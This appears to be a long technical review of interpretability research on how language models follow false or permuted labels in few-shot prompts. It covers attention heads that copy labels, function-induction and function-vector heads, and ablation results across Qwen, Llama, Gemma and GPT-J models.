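To study labels that can be false, Gao and Gao used classes with obvious names, such as animals and food. They wrote each prompt once with the right names as labels and once with the two names swapped, which makes it a permuted-label prompt with two classes. For both versions, they measured the margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations assign, so a positive margin on a swapped prompt means that the model favours the false answer.

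They divided the margin into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meaning of the words. With the right names, both favour the same label. With exchanged names, they favour different ones:

margin with right names = R + P

margin with exchanged names = R − P.

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. Qwen3-4B had average margins of 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R = 2.87 and P = 2.52, allowing for rounding. The demonstrations and the meaning of the words have almost equal influence and nearly cancel when they conflict. The remaining 0.35 nats gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the false label.

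This calculation assumes the demonstrations have the same influence in both versions. If the model follows them more readily when they agree with what the words mean, the difference is counted in P. R and P therefore describe two measurements, and the split alone doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms.

Removing components gives some evidence that it does. The heads that Gao and Gao identified using arbitrary labels preserved only a quarter to a half of R when the labels were meaningful words. A further search in Qwen3-4B found 110 more heads that matter for such labels, for a total of 189. The researchers then kept only these heads and the late MLPs working normally at the last arrow, and replaced all other heads' outputs with those from a different prompt of the same kind. R fell by 0.16 nats, well within the margin of error, but it disappeared when they kept 189 random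 heads instead.

P depends much more on other parts of the model. Removing the MLPs before the last layers worsened performance by 3.8 nats when the labels were the correct names, compared with 1.1 nats when they were arbitrary symbols.

The prompts that Halawi and colleagues used mostly have meaningful labels such as "positive" and "sport". Results from prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar" may therefore underestimate how many heads help copy false labels that have meaning.

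### Model size and instruction tuning

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* concluded that small models ignore flipped labels, and called following them an emergent ability, one that appears only in large enough models. Gao and Gao looked for the internal basis of this ability in four sizes of Qwen3. All values in the table are in nats, except the head counts.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
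|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with right names | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with exchanged names | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, following the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, following word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Heads whose removal raises P | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Sum of their separate effects on P | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Both R and P grow with model size, but R grows faster. At 0.6 billion parameters, they cancel almost exactly. At 8 billion, R exceeds P by 1.05 nats, which makes the odds nearly 3 to 1 in favor of the false label. So larger models in this family are more likely to repeat false labels from the demonstrations, even though their tendency to give the correct label is also stronger.

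The results agree with the earlier finding on the direction of the trend but differ on the small models. The demonstrations do influence the 0.6B model, but the meaning of the words offsets their effect. If the model ignored the demonstrations, R would be zero and the margin with exchanged names would be about −1.1. Readers, brakes and a repeat signal are all present at this size, so following flipped labels does not seem to require a component that only large models have.

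Gao and Gao suggest that brakes are an important part of the change. Brakes are heads that reduce the influence of word meaning, so removing them raises P. Their combined effect rises from 1.73 to 4.03 nats across the four models, along with the margin for exchanged names.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. R, P and the combined effect of the readers also rise from each model to the next, so a trend across only four models isn't enough to single out the brakes. The researchers also examined more heads in the larger models, 640 in each compared with 288 in each of the two smaller ones. The share of heads acting as brakes on word meaning is about 8% in the first three models and 12% in the largest, so much of the increase in their number comes from having more heads. The sum of the heads' separate effects may also differ from the effect of removing them together.

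Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, made both influences about two and a half times as strong in Qwen3-4B. R rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and P from 2.52 to 6.75. The margin with exchanged names is R minus P, or 0.55 nats, so the tuned model still slightly favours the false label. The 189 heads from the base model preserved 79% of R, which suggests that tuning mostly kept and strengthened the existing mechanism.

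*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* found that instruction tuning strengthens reliance on word meaning more than it strengthens the ability to learn new labels. The ratio of P to R in Qwen3-4B moves in the direction this predicts, from 0.88 to 0.92, but both numbers are too uncertain to confirm the finding.

### Copying without checking

None of the steps in this circuit tests whether a label is true. The writers record the class of the sentence, the readers match classes, and the repeat signal depends on how often labels occur. This fits the view that false induction heads also copy true labels. The model's knowledge of what the words mean also influences the answer, but mostly through other components.

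A much smaller model has a head that copies true and false information alike. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of equations such as "kc = f". The letters stand for elements of mathematical groups and change their meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model can learn what they mean only from the other equations in the same sequence.

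One head does nearly all of the copying. The researchers patched its output from sequences that contain the needed equation into sequences that don't, which raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average. Patching any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. When the model completes "kc =", this head attends to the answer of an earlier "kc = f" and promotes "f".

Todd and colleagues then inserted a false equation, "kc = j", into a sequence that also contained the true one. The head attended to both answers and promoted both. It can make a similar mistake when every equation is true. If "kc" has not appeared before, the head copies the answer to "ck", which can be wrong because the order of the elements matters in some of the groups. In more than 97% of cases, the head promoted the token it attended to, whether or not that token was right.

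The same head can also suppress a token. Each group has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. When a question includes the identity, the head attends to earlier equations that reveal which element is the identity and lowers that element's logit, so the model answers with the other element. One head may therefore copy or suppress tokens, depending on the prompt.

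This head matches particular letters and doesn't have to recognise a class, so it is closer to a literal induction head than to a false induction head. But it shows that training a model to give correct answers can produce a head that copies equations whether or not they are true. Copying an earlier equation is nearly always right in this task, so training puts little pressure on the head to distinguish the rare false one.

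### Readers and false induction heads

Qwen3-4B's readers may be false induction heads. They attend to labels and are sensitive to class, so on a two-class prompt they would get a positive prefix-matching score, the measure used to select the heads in GPT-J. Gao and Gao did not calculate that score or rank their heads by it, so this is an inference.

The third property, promoting the attended label, fits less well, because only about a third of the effect that twenty readers have on the answer goes directly to the logits. Late MLPs pass on about 40%, and late attention heads pass on the rest.

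The two studies also differ in how much of the copying they attribute to individual heads. Removing five heads closed more than a third of GPT-J's accuracy gap on average, whereas in Qwen3-4B about ninety readers contribute to the copying. Part of this difference comes from the measures used. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold an answer falls. If a model scores "sport" 0.3 nats above "plant/vegetable", removing heads that contribute 0.4 nats changes the answer, even if many other heads still promote "sport". A modest change in margin can therefore change accuracy a lot if enough prompts are close to the threshold.

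The models themselves may also differ. Yu and Ananiadou got large effects by removing six heads from GPT-J, which fits with copying being more concentrated there. They found the same in Llama-7B, which has 1,024 heads, nearly as many as Qwen3-4B's 1,152, so the number of heads alone doesn't explain the difference. However, Yu and Ananiadou selected heads for their effect on the answer, and Halawi and colleagues used zero ablation, whereas Gao and Gao replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and only at the last arrow. This milder intervention should produce smaller effects.

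The loss of 0.74 nats doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from prompts with arbitrary labels and doesn't measure how many false answers the readers cause. A direct comparison would be to rank Qwen3-4B's heads by prefix-matching score on permuted prompts, remove the top five, and measure the accuracy gap. If the gap hardly changed, the concentration of copying in five heads would seem to be specific to GPT-J or to result from how the 2023 experiment removed them.

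## Copying a label or applying a relabelling rule

A model that answers "sport" for "beet" may be copying the label from the lines about tomatoes and garlic. It could also first reach its own answer, "plant/vegetable", then infer from the demonstrations that "sport" replaces "plant/vegetable", and apply that rule. Both processes produce the same error, and most of the evidence for false induction heads is consistent with either.

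Neither overthinking nor attention distinguishes copying from relabelling. A model that swaps its own answer would also favour the right label in a middle layer and the false one at the end. The swap has a separate replacement for each class, and only the demonstrations about vegetables show which label replaces the right one for vegetables. A head that looks up this replacement would attend to "sport" after "tomato", just as a copying head would. Either kind of head raises the logit of "sport", and removing either should make the model more accurate.

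### Two tests that could separate them

One test is to save a head's output at the colon after "beet" and add it to a prompt without demonstrations, where the query is "hockey". A head that carries a copied label would raise "sport" there too, while one that carries the whole swap would raise "animal", the label that the swap assigns to sports.

The other test is to leave the model nothing to copy:

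```
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
tennis: animal
rabbit: plant/vegetable
beet:
```

None of these lines has the label "sport". If an instruction names the three possible labels, a model that infers a one-to-one swap could work out that vegetables get the remaining label, "sport". A head that copies the labels of similar demonstrations could not produce that label, because no demonstration is about vegetables. Halawi and colleagues ran neither test on GPT-J, but they ran a different one using labels with no meaning of their own.

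### The test with "A" and "B"

Halawi and colleagues considered whether a model simply learns new names for the classes, regardless of what the label words mean. If so, "Positive" on a negative review would be as arbitrary as "A", and the logit lens should give the same readings with either kind of label. They tested this on SST-2 film reviews by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and measuring accuracy at each layer with incorrect demonstrations.

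Stopping at a middle layer gave better accuracy than guessing with the ordinary words but not with the letters, although with the letters the middle layers still did better than the final one. Halawi and colleagues concluded that the truth of the labels is an important factor in their results, and the test supports this, at least for SST-2. The correct answers in the middle layers seem to depend on the meaning of "positive" and "negative".

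The decline with "A" and "B" needs a different interpretation. If the middle layers are no better than chance and the final layer is worse, the final layer must be below chance. But nothing outside the prompt makes "A" the right label for a positive review. An "incorrect" prompt just swaps which letter goes with which class, and a model that learns this pairing scores low. The late layers can therefore lower measured accuracy without overriding a true answer, which is further evidence that the late processing is not specific to falsehood.

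The test doesn't show whether the model copies "B" from similar reviews, as the reader heads in Qwen3-4B copy "foo" and "bar", or drafts "positive" and then translates it into "B". The accuracy measure compares only the probabilities of the two letters, so it would not detect a draft of the word "positive". The test also covers whole layers and did not remove the five heads.

### A task whose answer is not in the prompt

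*Function Induction and Task Generalization*, by Qinyuan Ye, Robin Jia and Xiang Ren, uses a task in which copying an earlier answer does not work:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

Each answer is one too high. A model that does the arithmetic correctly would answer 6, and one that follows the demonstrations would answer 7, which does not appear in the prompt.

Ye, Jia and Ren tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. They never included the right answer among the demonstrations' answers. All six models learned the altered task to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations. Models of this size can therefore infer a simple rule from false demonstrations and apply it to a new case.

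In a separate comparison, Gemma-2 (9B) and Mistral (7B) were more accurate when the right answer appeared in a demonstration. For example, a head that matches sums of 6 could copy the 7 from the line "4+2=7". Ye, Jia and Ren took this as a sign that the two models rely more on copying than on the rule, but cautioned that a firm conclusion would need more rigorous analysis.

### Path patching and three groups of heads

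To find the heads responsible for the extra 1 in Gemma-2, the researchers used *path patching*, a more selective form of activation patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets everything downstream respond. Path patching measures the effect along one chosen route:

1. Run the model on the ordinary prompt ("1+1=2", "2+2=4", "3+3=") and on the altered one, and save the activations.
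2. In the altered run, replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary run.
3. Let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the values that one later head reads.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from 7 back towards 6.

The measure is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. Suppose this difference is 7 on the ordinary prompt and −1 on the altered one. If patching a head moves the difference from −1 to 1, that route accounts for 2 of the 8 units between the two prompts, or 25%.

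Ten of Gemma-2's 672 heads each had a direct effect of more than 2% on the output, and one of them, in layer 39, accounted for 27%. The researchers then used the values read by the most relevant heads as new targets and found eight more heads upstream.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From each demonstration's answer to the "=" before it | Record how the answer differs from the expected one |
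| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the last "=" to the earlier answers | Retrieve this difference and apply it to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | To the current token and the start of the text | Combine the evidence for the final answer |

On this account, the model has already predicted "2" at the equals sign in "1+1=". When the next token is "3", the previous-token heads record the mismatch at that position. At the end of the prompt, the function induction heads collect these records and add 1 to the predicted answer for "3+3". This circuit resembles the one for literal induction, except that its heads pass on a numerical offset instead of a token.

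Some details remain unexplained. One function induction head is in layer 25, before all the previous-token heads the researchers found, so it can't be using their output. The consolidation heads as a group favour the ordinary answer, and Ye, Jia and Ren say the heads' exact role is unclear. The three groups together recover 78% of the difference between the two prompts.

### What the six heads carry

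With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 got 86% of the altered sums right. Ye, Jia and Ren then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs from the ordinary prompt. Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

The replacement outputs came from a prompt that demonstrates ordinary addition, so they might have pushed the model towards 6 on their own. To check this, the researchers also tried setting the six outputs to zero and, separately, replacing them with averages, and got the same result each time. This result is cleaner than that of the GPT-J ablation, where removing five heads closed about a third of the gap, though the arithmetic task is much simpler and more uniform than fourteen text datasets.

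Ye, Jia and Ren also ran the first of the two tests above, moving the heads' outputs to another prompt. They took prompts that repeat a number, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", added the outputs from the altered sums, and recorded how the logits of all ten digits changed. The effect depended on the number in the new prompt, whereas a copied answer would have raised the same digit's logit every time. One head raised the logit of the digit one above the new number, another lowered the logit of the number itself, and a third raised the logits of all larger digits. The combined outputs of nine heads (the six and three weaker ones) favoured the next digit up.

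This is good evidence that the heads carry a rule. The researchers found similar heads in Llama-3 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Llama-2 (7B). In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding 2, and the model got only 6% of the altered single-digit sums right.

### How this bears on false induction heads

Ye, Jia and Ren relate their result to false induction heads by describing both tasks as two steps, z = f(g(x)). In off-by-one addition, g is ordinary addition and f adds 1. With permuted labels, g is the ordinary classification and f is the permutation, for example replacing "Business" with "Sci/Tech". They consider their findings consistent with those of Halawi and colleagues, and describe the permutation as a conditional form of copying. Copying would then be the simplest case of a more general operation in which late heads modify an answer produced by earlier layers.

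The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't show that GPT-J applies a rule to permuted labels. Adding 1 is the same operation in every demonstration, so a model can apply it to a sum it has never seen. A permutation of "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal" has no such general rule, so unless a model works by elimination, it can learn how vegetables are relabelled only from demonstrations about vegetables. Looking up the new label for vegetables is then nearly the same computation as copying the label of a similar demonstration. The remaining dispute is over whether the head matches the input's class or the model's draft answer, and whether it passes on the label itself or a change to the draft.

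The experiment with shifted multiple-choice questions is a closer parallel. Gemma-2 saw 16 questions from subjects such as high school government and politics, each answered with the letter after the correct one (C if the right answer was B). Replacing the six heads found on arithmetic left the model following the shift on 12% of questions, and replacing nine left it close to 0%. Questions that share a correct letter usually have nothing else in common, so a head that matches their topics would not help, and the draft answer must matter here. Heads that shift numbers evidently also help to shift letters. But the alphabet has an order, which gives the model a rule to find, while most of the label sets that Halawi and colleagues permuted have no order.

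The researchers claim only to have found a case of function induction. All their tasks involve a shift in the second step, and they do not suggest that one mechanism handles every kind of rule.

Their warning about zeroing heads to make a model more truthful is based on results from two other tasks. One is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Removing the nine heads reduced Gemma-2's accuracy on it to zero. The other is addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 = 50. The model seems to treat this as ordinary addition with an occasional correction. In 100 sums where both digits need correcting, it corrected both in 16 with the six heads intact and in none after they were removed.

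In base 8, the model has little ability to lose. In another 100 sums, where the ordinary answer is also right in base 8, the intact model wrongly changed seven answers and the model without the heads changed none. The cipher is the better example of a useful skill that depends on heads that also help the model repeat errors. Ye, Jia and Ren extend the warning to false induction heads by analogy, since they did not remove GPT-J's five heads on these tasks. Removing those five heads did reduce accuracy on correctly labelled TREC questions, which also supports the warning.

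### The case for induction heads

More broadly, researchers disagree about whether few-shot learning depends on copying at all. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, argues that induction heads are important to it, using results from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

In one of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the model labels pairs of words. A fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", are labelled "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession, such as "couch soldier", are labelled "Bar". They left out demonstrations such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so that models had to match categories of words. With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B was right 83.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 51.6%, about chance, when the outputs of the 3% of heads with the highest literal induction scores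 were replaced by their averages. It fell only to 78.8% when the same was done to random heads from the same layers.

Blocking only the attention that follows the induction pattern, while leaving the heads in place, gave 56.9%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing that attention. But the block covered every token that had followed a colon, including the labels of both classes. The result shows that the heads need to attend to labels and earlier words, but not that they must select labels of the right class.

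On ordinary datasets, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improve accuracy over none. For Llama-3-8B on SST-2, removing 1% of heads eliminated the improvement and left accuracy slightly lower than without demonstrations.

These results support part of the hypothesis about false induction heads. Heads that perform literal induction can also help a model match similar examples, and models depend on them to use labels. But Crosbie and Shutova tested only correct or arbitrary labels, and note that their experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms.

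### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism in which a small number of attention heads carry a *function vector*, which represents the task demonstrated in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word.

To find the heads, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts for the same task with shuffled answers, which no longer show any consistent relation between input and output. In these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

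effect of head h = p(correct answer, with h replaced) − p(correct answer, with h unchanged).

Heads with a large effect, averaged over many tasks, evidently carry information about the task. For GPT-J, the researchers took the ten with the largest effects. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on it:

v_t = Σ ā_h(t).

They added this vector to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 9 on six tasks, including antonyms, French translations and capital cities. With shuffled answers in the prompt, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. With no demonstrations, it rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Both results cover only queries that GPT-J gets right after ten correct demonstrations. In Llama 2 (70B), the vector raised accuracy with shuffled answers from 52.3% to 96.5%.

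A function vector for antonyms can't be a copied answer, because the same vector leads to a different word for each query. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) constructs function vectors differently, ranking heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from a predicted average, so the idea of a function vector doesn't depend on one method of selecting heads.

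Permuted labels in false demonstrations might therefore produce a function vector for the wrong task. GPT-J would then represent a rule such as "call vegetables sport" and apply it to "beet". This is the relabelling account with a more specific proposal for how the model stores the rule. Like false induction heads, the ten heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations.

Function-vector heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, whereas false induction heads become common only around the critical layer, between layers 13 and 14. They could therefore help explain the part of GPT-J's accuracy gap that exists by layer 16 and that removing later heads cannot close. Todd and colleagues used shuffled answers, so their results don't show whether a consistent permutation produces a function vector.

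Function-vector heads are also different from the function induction heads that add 1. In Llama-2 (7B), the ten strongest function-vector heads are all before layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye, Jia and Ren suggest that the later heads do a similar job in tasks whose second step modifies an earlier result.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the two groups shared no heads. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing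 the heads with the highest induction scores therefore tends to remove some heads that also carry task information.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations, including those of Crosbie and Shutova, may have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that were also function-vector heads.

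Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as Olsson and colleagues had done. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier work therefore arises because "in-context learning" has been used to mean two different things. This does not explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

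The choice of tasks may explain some of that disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes translation and capital cities. The right answer to such a query is usually absent from the demonstrations, so a head that only copies can't provide it. Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks in which a few labels recur, as they do in permuted-label prompts. Copying may well matter more in these cases.

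Because the experiment spares the heads with both properties, it shows that a model can do without heads that mainly perform literal induction, but copying by the spared heads may still matter. A head that matches inputs by class could also have only a moderate induction score.

The hypothesis of Halawi and colleagues is compatible with the finding that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, because it concerns errors on prompts with false labels, which Yin and Steinhardt did not test. Their result does add to the doubt about whether the five heads in GPT-J also carry task information. Measuring those heads' function-vector scores would help to settle this.

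### Correct answers with labels that never appeared

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, object that copying does not fully explain few-shot learning. If every demonstration in a prompt of film reviews has the label "negative", copying can only produce "negative". Yet models sometimes answer "positive" when the review they are asked to label is favourable.

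Cho and colleagues propose that demonstrations help by filtering what the model represents about the query. Given "Donald Trump, label:" without demonstrations, a model might answer "President" when the intended task was to name a gender. Demonstrations would suppress the information irrelevant to the task. The researchers looked for heads whose removal weakened this filtering and called them *denoising heads*. These heads rarely overlap with heads that attend strongly to labels, and the one the researchers examined most closely attends mostly to the query and hardly at all to the labels.

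The next table shows percent accuracy with eight demonstrations, averaged over six classification datasets. The models could answer with any token in their vocabulary, which is harder than choosing between given labels.

| Model | Query's label | All heads intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | shown | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | never shown | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
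| Llama-3-8B | shown | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | never shown | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | shown | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | never shown | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | shown | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | never shown | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

The models give some correct answers that they could not have copied from a demonstration, so copying can't be the only mechanism. But accuracy drops by about 30 to 60 points when the label is missing from the demonstrations. Copying would explain this drop, and so would a model's uncertainty about which word to use, since "good" would count as wrong if the expected label was "positive". Cho and colleagues think that induction heads contribute more to accuracy than denoising heads do.

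Cho and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of head account for almost all few-shot learning, because removing the denoising heads takes accuracy on missing labels to nearly zero. Accuracy falls that far only in the smallest model. The larger models keep between 7.5% and 37.5%, which Cho and colleagues attribute to having searched only some of the layers for denoising heads. Their account also doesn't cover tasks that pair each input with its own output, such as naming capital cities, where a filter of this kind did not help a model.

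The objection is weak against false induction heads as Halawi and colleagues define them, because in their permuted prompts the false label normally appears next to several inputs of the query's class, where a head can copy it. The filtering account is more relevant to random labels, which give a model no consistent error to repeat. Cho and colleagues found that random labels weaken the filtering, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a less clear representation of the task.

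Their prompts with missing labels could also use permuted labels, which would amount to the test with no vegetables in the demonstrations. A model that answered "sport" for "beet" there would have to be applying a relabelling rule. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because most of these models rarely produce an unseen label even when all the demonstrations are correct.

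## Prompts with one wrong example, identical labels or injected instructions

With permuted labels, several demonstrations of the query's class have the same false label, so a head that matches by class always has a false label to copy. Other misleading prompts lack this structure. They may contain one wrong example among several correct ones, the same label on every example, or an instruction to give a wrong answer. Language models make systematic errors on all three kinds of prompt, but none of the experiments with these prompts ranked attention heads by prefix-matching score. Any role for false induction heads therefore has to be inferred from how closely the errors and the heads involved resemble those in GPT-J.

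### One wrong example among correct ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when a single demonstration contradicts the rest. They chose two tasks that a model can't solve without demonstrations. In *operator induction*, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. A prompt with one wrong example might look like this:

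```
2 ? 5 = 7
8 ? 3 = 11
4 ? 5 = 20
7 ? 5 = 12
6 ? 3 =
```

Three examples show addition, but "4 ? 5 = 20" shows multiplication. A model that follows the majority answers 9, and one that follows the odd example answers 18. The other task uses invented words for colours and objects. A made-up adjective might mean "purple" in three examples and "blue" in the fourth.

The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without demonstrations, these models got 32% to 42% of the operator questions right, about the same as guessing among three operators. They got at most 8% of the invented words right. With four correct demonstrations, every model scored at least 82% on both tasks.

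A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 points on operator induction. Accuracy fell even when seven of eight examples supported the right rule. The drop also depended on where the wrong example appeared in the prompt, although each example provides the same amount of evidence.

When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed that example's operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests that the models follow the wrong example and aren't just confused by it. The baseline for comparison is about 50%, though, because a confused model that picked one of the two wrong operators at random would follow the example about half of the time.

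This kind of error differs from those that Halawi and colleagues studied. Their models could usually classify a review or a vegetable without help, so the false labels conflicted with what the model already knew. In operator induction, the model doesn't independently know the answer, and one demonstration conflicts with the others. A head also couldn't copy either answer from the prompt above, since neither 9 nor 18 appears there. A model that answers 18 has applied multiplication to new numbers, which is closer to the off-by-one addition that Ye, Jia and Ren studied than to label copying. In the invented-word task, by contrast, a head could copy "blue".

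### What the model represents about the two rules

Jiao and colleagues measured accuracy after the models had reasoned step by step, with Qwen3 in its extended thinking mode. To study the models' internals, they changed the prompt to ask for the operator's name immediately. Their internal measurements therefore describe a quick decision, which may differ from the one a model reaches after several hundred words of reasoning.

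Jiao and colleagues first trained probes to detect each operator in the residual stream. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes detected both the right and the wrong rule, most clearly from the early to middle layers. They interpret this as two rules competing inside the model. However, they had trained each probe to detect whether a rule occurs anywhere in the demonstrations, including in prompts where only one of four examples shows it. A positive reading therefore means that the model represents the wrong example, which it would also have to do to keep that example from affecting its answer.

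The logit lens gave near-zero probabilities for all the operators until the late layers, where the probabilities of the right and wrong operators rose together. At the last layer with reported figures, the right operator had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. With only correct demonstrations, the right operator had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one zero.

These readings show no overthinking. The right operator stays ahead of the wrong one in nearly every layer where either is readable, so later layers don't spoil a good answer from a middle layer. This makes sense if overthinking depends on knowledge the model has without the demonstrations.

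### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that the error arises in two stages. Some earlier heads, which they call *vulnerability heads*, give too much weight to particular positions in the prompt, so a wrong example there has a large effect. Later heads, which they call *susceptible heads*, then fail to follow the majority of the examples.

The vulnerability score of head h for the demonstration at position p is the product of two quantities:

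A_h(p) = average attention from the end of the query to the tokens of demonstration p

S_h(p) = ‖o_wrong − o_correct‖ / ‖o_correct‖

Here o is the head's output at the end of the query, and the double bars denote vector length. S measures how much the output changes, relative to its normal size, when demonstration p is wrong. If a head's attention to the last demonstration averages 0.02 per token, and its output changes by 40% when that demonstration is wrong, its score is 0.008. Attention and output change were only weakly correlated across heads, so each adds information. High scores were concentrated in early to middle layers.

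The score ignores the direction of the change. A head could score high because it carries the number 20 instead of 9, even if this doesn't affect which operator the model chooses.

The susceptibility score does take direction into account. Let g be the amount by which a head's output favours the right operator over the wrong one, in logits. Then

susceptibility = g(all demonstrations correct) − g(one demonstration wrong).

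A head that adds 0.5 in favour of addition when all the examples are correct, but only 0.1 when one is wrong, has a susceptibility of 0.4. Heads with high susceptibility were mostly in the late layers.

Like false induction heads, susceptible heads are in late layers, affect the logits directly, and shift their output towards the false answer when a demonstration is false. But their definition is much looser. The head in the example still favours the right operator after the change, whereas the heads in GPT-J favoured the false label. Any head that normally passes on the right answer would also get a positive score if the rest of the model had become less certain.

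The susceptibility score also doesn't measure attention. A susceptible head might attend to the wrong example and copy from it, or it might pass on a mixture that earlier heads wrote at the end of the query. Class sensitivity hardly applies here, because the correct demonstrations all follow a single rule, so there are no classes to tell apart. Some susceptible heads may also be false induction heads, but their definition doesn't require it.

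### What masking these heads gains

Jiao and colleagues tested whether the heads cause errors by masking 5, 8 or 10 of them and measuring accuracy on operator induction with one wrong example. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in percent, with 10 heads masked.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5 | +8.2 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6 | +1.9 | −4.2 |
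| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.9 |

The two largest accuracy gains among the 24 results were 11.1%, from masking eight vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and 10.3%, from masking five susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. The median gain was about 2%. The uncertainties are mostly between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, so several of the smaller gains could individually be noise. But masking random heads lowered accuracy in every case, which makes the overall pattern fairly convincing.

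The gains are relative, so they are smaller than they look. If a wrong example lowered a model's accuracy from 85% to 69%, a relative gain of 2% would restore 1.4 points, less than a tenth of the loss, and a gain of 10% would restore about 7 points. Removing five heads from GPT-J closed more than a third of its accuracy gap on average, so the effect there was usually larger than it was here. Jiao and colleagues also don't report how masking affects accuracy when every demonstration is correct, so any harm from removing these heads is unknown.

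The susceptible heads seem to have a fairly general function. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same for operator induction and invented words, whereas two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than one on average. Only 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads were the same for both.

Masking the ten heads that were most susceptible on invented words improved performance on operator induction by 3.8%, averaged over the models. Masking the ten heads chosen on operator induction itself improved it by 3.2% on average, so the choice of task made little difference. Similarly, Halawi and colleagues found that heads selected on a toy task also mattered for film reviews. In both cases, a few late heads pass on false information from demonstrations in more than one task.

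Some evidence also links the two stages. Masking vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility scores of some of the most susceptible late heads more than masking random heads did. It also reduced the variation in accuracy loss between positions by 12% to 23%, which fits the idea that these heads give some positions too much weight.

### Which earlier continuation a head follows

If a prompt contains conflicting examples, the answer depends on which of them an induction head attends to. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by repeating a line from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, so that each token had several earlier occurrences to match. In one layer, one induction head attended most to the most recent repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third attended to all of them about equally.

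Such differences between heads could explain why the position of a wrong example matters. A head that attends most to the latest match would copy a wrong label mainly when the error is near the end of the prompt, and a head that attends most to the first match would do so mainly when the error is at the start. The overall effect would depend on which heads influence the answer more.
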